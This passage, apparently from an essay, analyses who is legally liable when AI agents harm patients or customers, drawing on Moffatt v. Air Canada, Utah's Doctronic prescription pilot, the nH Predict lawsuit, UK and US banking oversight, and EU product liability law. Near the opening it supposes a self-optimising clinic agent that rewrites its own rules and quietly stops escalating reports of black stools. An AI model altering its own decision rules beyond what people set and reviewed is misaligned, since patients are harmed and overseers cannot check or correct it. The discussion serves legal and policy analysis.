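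A self-optimising clinic agent could fit this description. Iron tablets also turn stools black. If most patients who mentioned black stools were taking iron and came to no harm, the agent might learn to stop escalating reports of black stools. No person would have written that rule or, perhaps, even seen it.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because the clinic could predict that an agent free to rewrite its own rules would eventually make a mistake, even if it could not predict this one. The clinic chose to allow the rewriting and could have required tests first. The gap is therefore smaller than Matthias suggests, but it remains when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still failed, because the patient then cannot win a negligence claim.

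The usual answer is that organisations have always been responsible for what they delegate. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. This contradicted another page on the site. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

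The decision is useful against a company that tries to blame its software, but the case was easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot, the correct rule was in writing, and his loss was the difference between two fares. The patient with the ulcer has none of these advantages. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also found that Air Canada had been careless, so the case doesn't establish that a company must pay when it has been careful.

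If a hospital's pharmacist makes a careless mistake at work, the hospital normally has to pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised the pharmacist perfectly, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. Software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so this rule doesn't automatically apply to AI agents. A hospital that replaces the pharmacist with an agent might therefore owe less for the same mistake. Courts or legislators could prevent this by treating the agent's error as the hospital's own whenever the same error by an employee would have been negligent.

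### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Legal uncertainty also makes it tempting to blame whoever was closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

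In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. US accident investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety management, including its failure to keep operators from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Operators are often partly at fault in such cases, as she was, and this makes it easy to stop looking for other causes.

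The pharmacist who has 48 seconds for each prescription is in a similar position. An investigator who looked at any one of the wrong prescriptions would find a missed warning and a signature, and would have to check the rota to see that careful review was impossible. It seems fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if the reviewer had enough time, the relevant facts and real power to refuse. Otherwise, the manager who set the pace should answer.

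Clinicians could even be held responsible for software their employer never bought. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that ordinary malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients whether they have taken prescribing advice from an AI. They describe a chatbot that found no interaction between the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart drug, although any prescriber would recognise the danger. Asking is sensible, but if courts made it a duty, patients could find it easier to sue their doctor than the chatbot's developer.

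### What Utah waived, and what it left in place

Utah's prescription pilot tests these questions in practice. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, the state will not penalise the company for using AI to authorise renewals without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Anyone the AI harms can still sue Doctronic and seek any legal remedy. The company must also protect the two state agencies involved from claims that arise from its work.

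The state office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, so that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order", and that licensing standards for physicians are unchanged. But under the contract, the licensing division will not enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a provider who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A patient can still hold that physician accountable in court, but the division, which has the power to suspend licences, largely will not.

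Under that wording, a named physician who phones a patient to check a symptom could lose the protection, while one who never checks keeps it. The state probably meant to avoid punishing doctors for decisions they did not make. It could do that without discouraging contact by protecting any physician who intervenes in good faith.

Another waiver could make a patient's case harder to prove. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the contract exempts Doctronic's AI from this duty. Doctronic promised to log every decision point for review, and a patient might also get the transcript of her interview under federal privacy law or through a lawsuit. But giving each patient a copy automatically would be better, since the transcript would be the best evidence of what she told the AI.

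A state can't waive federal law. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. In January, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the agency had declined to comment and said the matter was outside its remit. Lowell Schiller, the FDA's former chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the state or later require the technology to comply. By July, the FDA was saying that it had not authorised any AI chatbot but would show restraint, according to The Insider.

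The FDA's restraint means that the AI reaches patients without a prior federal review, but it may also help patients who sue. The US Supreme Court decided in 2008 that the FDA's most rigorous form of device approval blocks many injury claims under state law. A company that never went through that approval cannot use this defense.

### Doctronic's insurance and Mello's criticism

In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Doctronic said it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the policy holds the system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. If a court applied that standard, the 97 correct answers in the earlier example would not excuse the three wrong ones. But courts are not bound by the terms of an insurance policy, and a policy normally pays only once the company is liable or agrees to settle.

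The amount of insurance matters because the same software error can harm many patients. Many US physicians carry insurance that pays up to $1 million a claim and $3 million a year. If one fault harmed 20 patients and each had a claim worth $400,000, the total would be $8 million. A start-up with the same limits as those physicians would have to pay the other $5 million itself. The state lets companies insure themselves instead, but then patients depend entirely on the company having the money.

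In March 2026, Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability, that there was little evidence of how the system performed before its release, and that nobody planned an independent evaluation. She found the contract unclear on what Doctronic would owe if its errors injured patients. She told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI has a doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

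Utah has since answered part of this criticism. Its slides for the licensing board list an independent evaluation and new terms to clarify liability, and name Mello as a member of its advisory group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and that they must insure against the AI's errors or self-insure before they enrol a patient. These are improvements, but the October 2025 contract's list of Doctronic's obligations includes neither requirement. Patients would be safer if the state wrote both into the contract.

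Mello is also concerned that AI prescription renewals could lead to missed diagnoses, which would be almost impossible to sue over. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check for other problems. If an AI renews the drug and a cancer goes unnoticed for a year, the patient would have to prove that she would otherwise have seen a doctor, that the doctor would have found the cancer, and that finding it earlier would have changed the outcome.

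Mello's warning about "scope creep" applies to Doctronic's updates. The contract requires written approval for amendments to the company's proposal, but the proposal already allows regular updates to safety settings, so an important change might not need fresh approval. The scope of the whole programme can also expand. When the Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot in April, it listed the ban on starting new prescriptions among the safeguards. By October, Utah had approved Nolla's acne service, its first AI pilot to write initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

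Utah took some care with that expansion. Nolla's separate agreement covers only low-risk creams, and two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the service to full human review. Utah has also amended Doctronic's agreement so that the 250-prescription threshold applies to each drug class separately. Doctronic's initial term ran to October 2026, and the contract requires a report, within 30 days of the term's end, on any harm to users and any lawsuits. That report should inform any further expansion.

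### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, is trying to hold his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, responsible for an algorithm's recommendation. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that an algorithm called nH Predict made the decision to stop paying. The tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

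The table separates the plaintiffs' claims from the court's decisions, as described in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

| Point | Status by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The algorithm replaced doctors' judgement | Alleged; UnitedHealth has said that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions |
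| About 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but only 0.2% of patients appealed | Alleged |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length or risk discipline | Reported from internal company documents; not a court finding |
| Federal law does not block the breach-of-contract claims | Decided in February 2025 |
| UnitedHealth must disclose how the tool was built and whether it was meant to replace doctors | Ordered in March 2026 |
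| The families may sue on behalf of all affected patients | Not yet decided |

No court has found that nH Predict wrongly denied care. At this early stage, a judge deciding whether a claim can proceed assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

The "90% error rate" in many headlines misstates even the allegation. If 0.2% of 100,000 denials led to an appeal and 90% of the appeals succeeded, that would be 180 reversals out of 200 appeals, with the other 99,800 denials untested. The true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%, because people with strong cases may be much more likely to appeal. The families have better support from federal investigators, who found that insurers overturned 97% of the appealed denials that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth had processed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, though that figure also covers only denials that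 patients challenged.

The surviving claims avoid much of the difficulty of proving that software is defective. The families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. If the contract promised a decision by clinical staff, they need to show that an algorithm effectively decided instead, but they don't have to explain how it works. Companies that want agents to run their operations should check what they have already promised customers about who decides.

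### Managers who answer personally

Unlike a lawsuit, UK financial regulation assigns responsibility to a specific person before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager in a bank or other covered firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, provided it proves the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

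Managers remain responsible for work they hand to a supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB was supervising the supplier properly and that the supplier was ready. A manager who relied on an AI vendor's assurances without testing them could expect similar treatment.

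In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) concludes that the regime still applies to AI. No firm that responded wanted to change its model of accountability. But Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change over time and firms depend on outside developers and other companies' agents. If an agent rewrites its decision rule every week, a manager can't review every version. Taking "reasonable steps" would then have to mean setting and testing limits on what the agent can change, rather than knowing about each change.

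The regime gives managers a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't compensate customers. A fine goes to the state, and the customer with the missing £4,800 must still claim from her bank. She would be worse off if she had used a general-purpose AI tool outside the regulated system. Mills reports that about 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, although few realise that the formal routes to redress don't apply.

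The FCA has told firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses, and these reports could help other firms' customers. If a bank reported a near-miss, such as a blocked payment to a fraudster's account, the FCA could warn every other bank that uses the same agent before its customers lose money.

US bank supervisors have traditionally focused on the model rather than on a named manager. Their 2011 guidance on model risk called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its builders and have enough influence to get it changed. It applied the same principles to models bought from vendors. Supervisors can use the guidance to press a bank to improve its controls, but it does not give customers a right to sue. Periodic model review is also less suited to agents, because changing an agent's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour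 without changing the model.

### Europe's oversight duties and new product rules

The EU's AI Act is meant to keep human reviewers from taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A hospital that gave its pharmacist 48 seconds a case would struggle to argue that it had met the spirit of that duty.

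The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The duties will not apply to many enterprise agents, because the Act does not list ordering stock or paying invoices as high-risk uses.

The new Product Liability Directive will help injured people sooner. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software as a product, so a patient must prove that a defect in the agent caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology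 makes proof excessively difficult and her explanation is likely right.

The directive also covers the developer of a language model built into a supplier's agent, because makers of defective components can be liable. Manufacturers stay responsible for defects in updates they control, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. This narrows the gap Matthias described, because a patient no longer has to find a person who could have predicted what the agent would learn.

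The directive would not help the bank customer, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. She would have to rely on payment rules, her contract with the bank or an ordinary negligence claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

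A hospital that modifies its agent could also be treated as the manufacturer. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Retraining the agent on the hospital's own patients, so that it escalates different cases, might count as a substantial modification, though changing a spending cap probably would not. Before a hospital lets an agent redesign a clinical pathway, it should agree in writing with the supplier which changes the supplier will still answer for.
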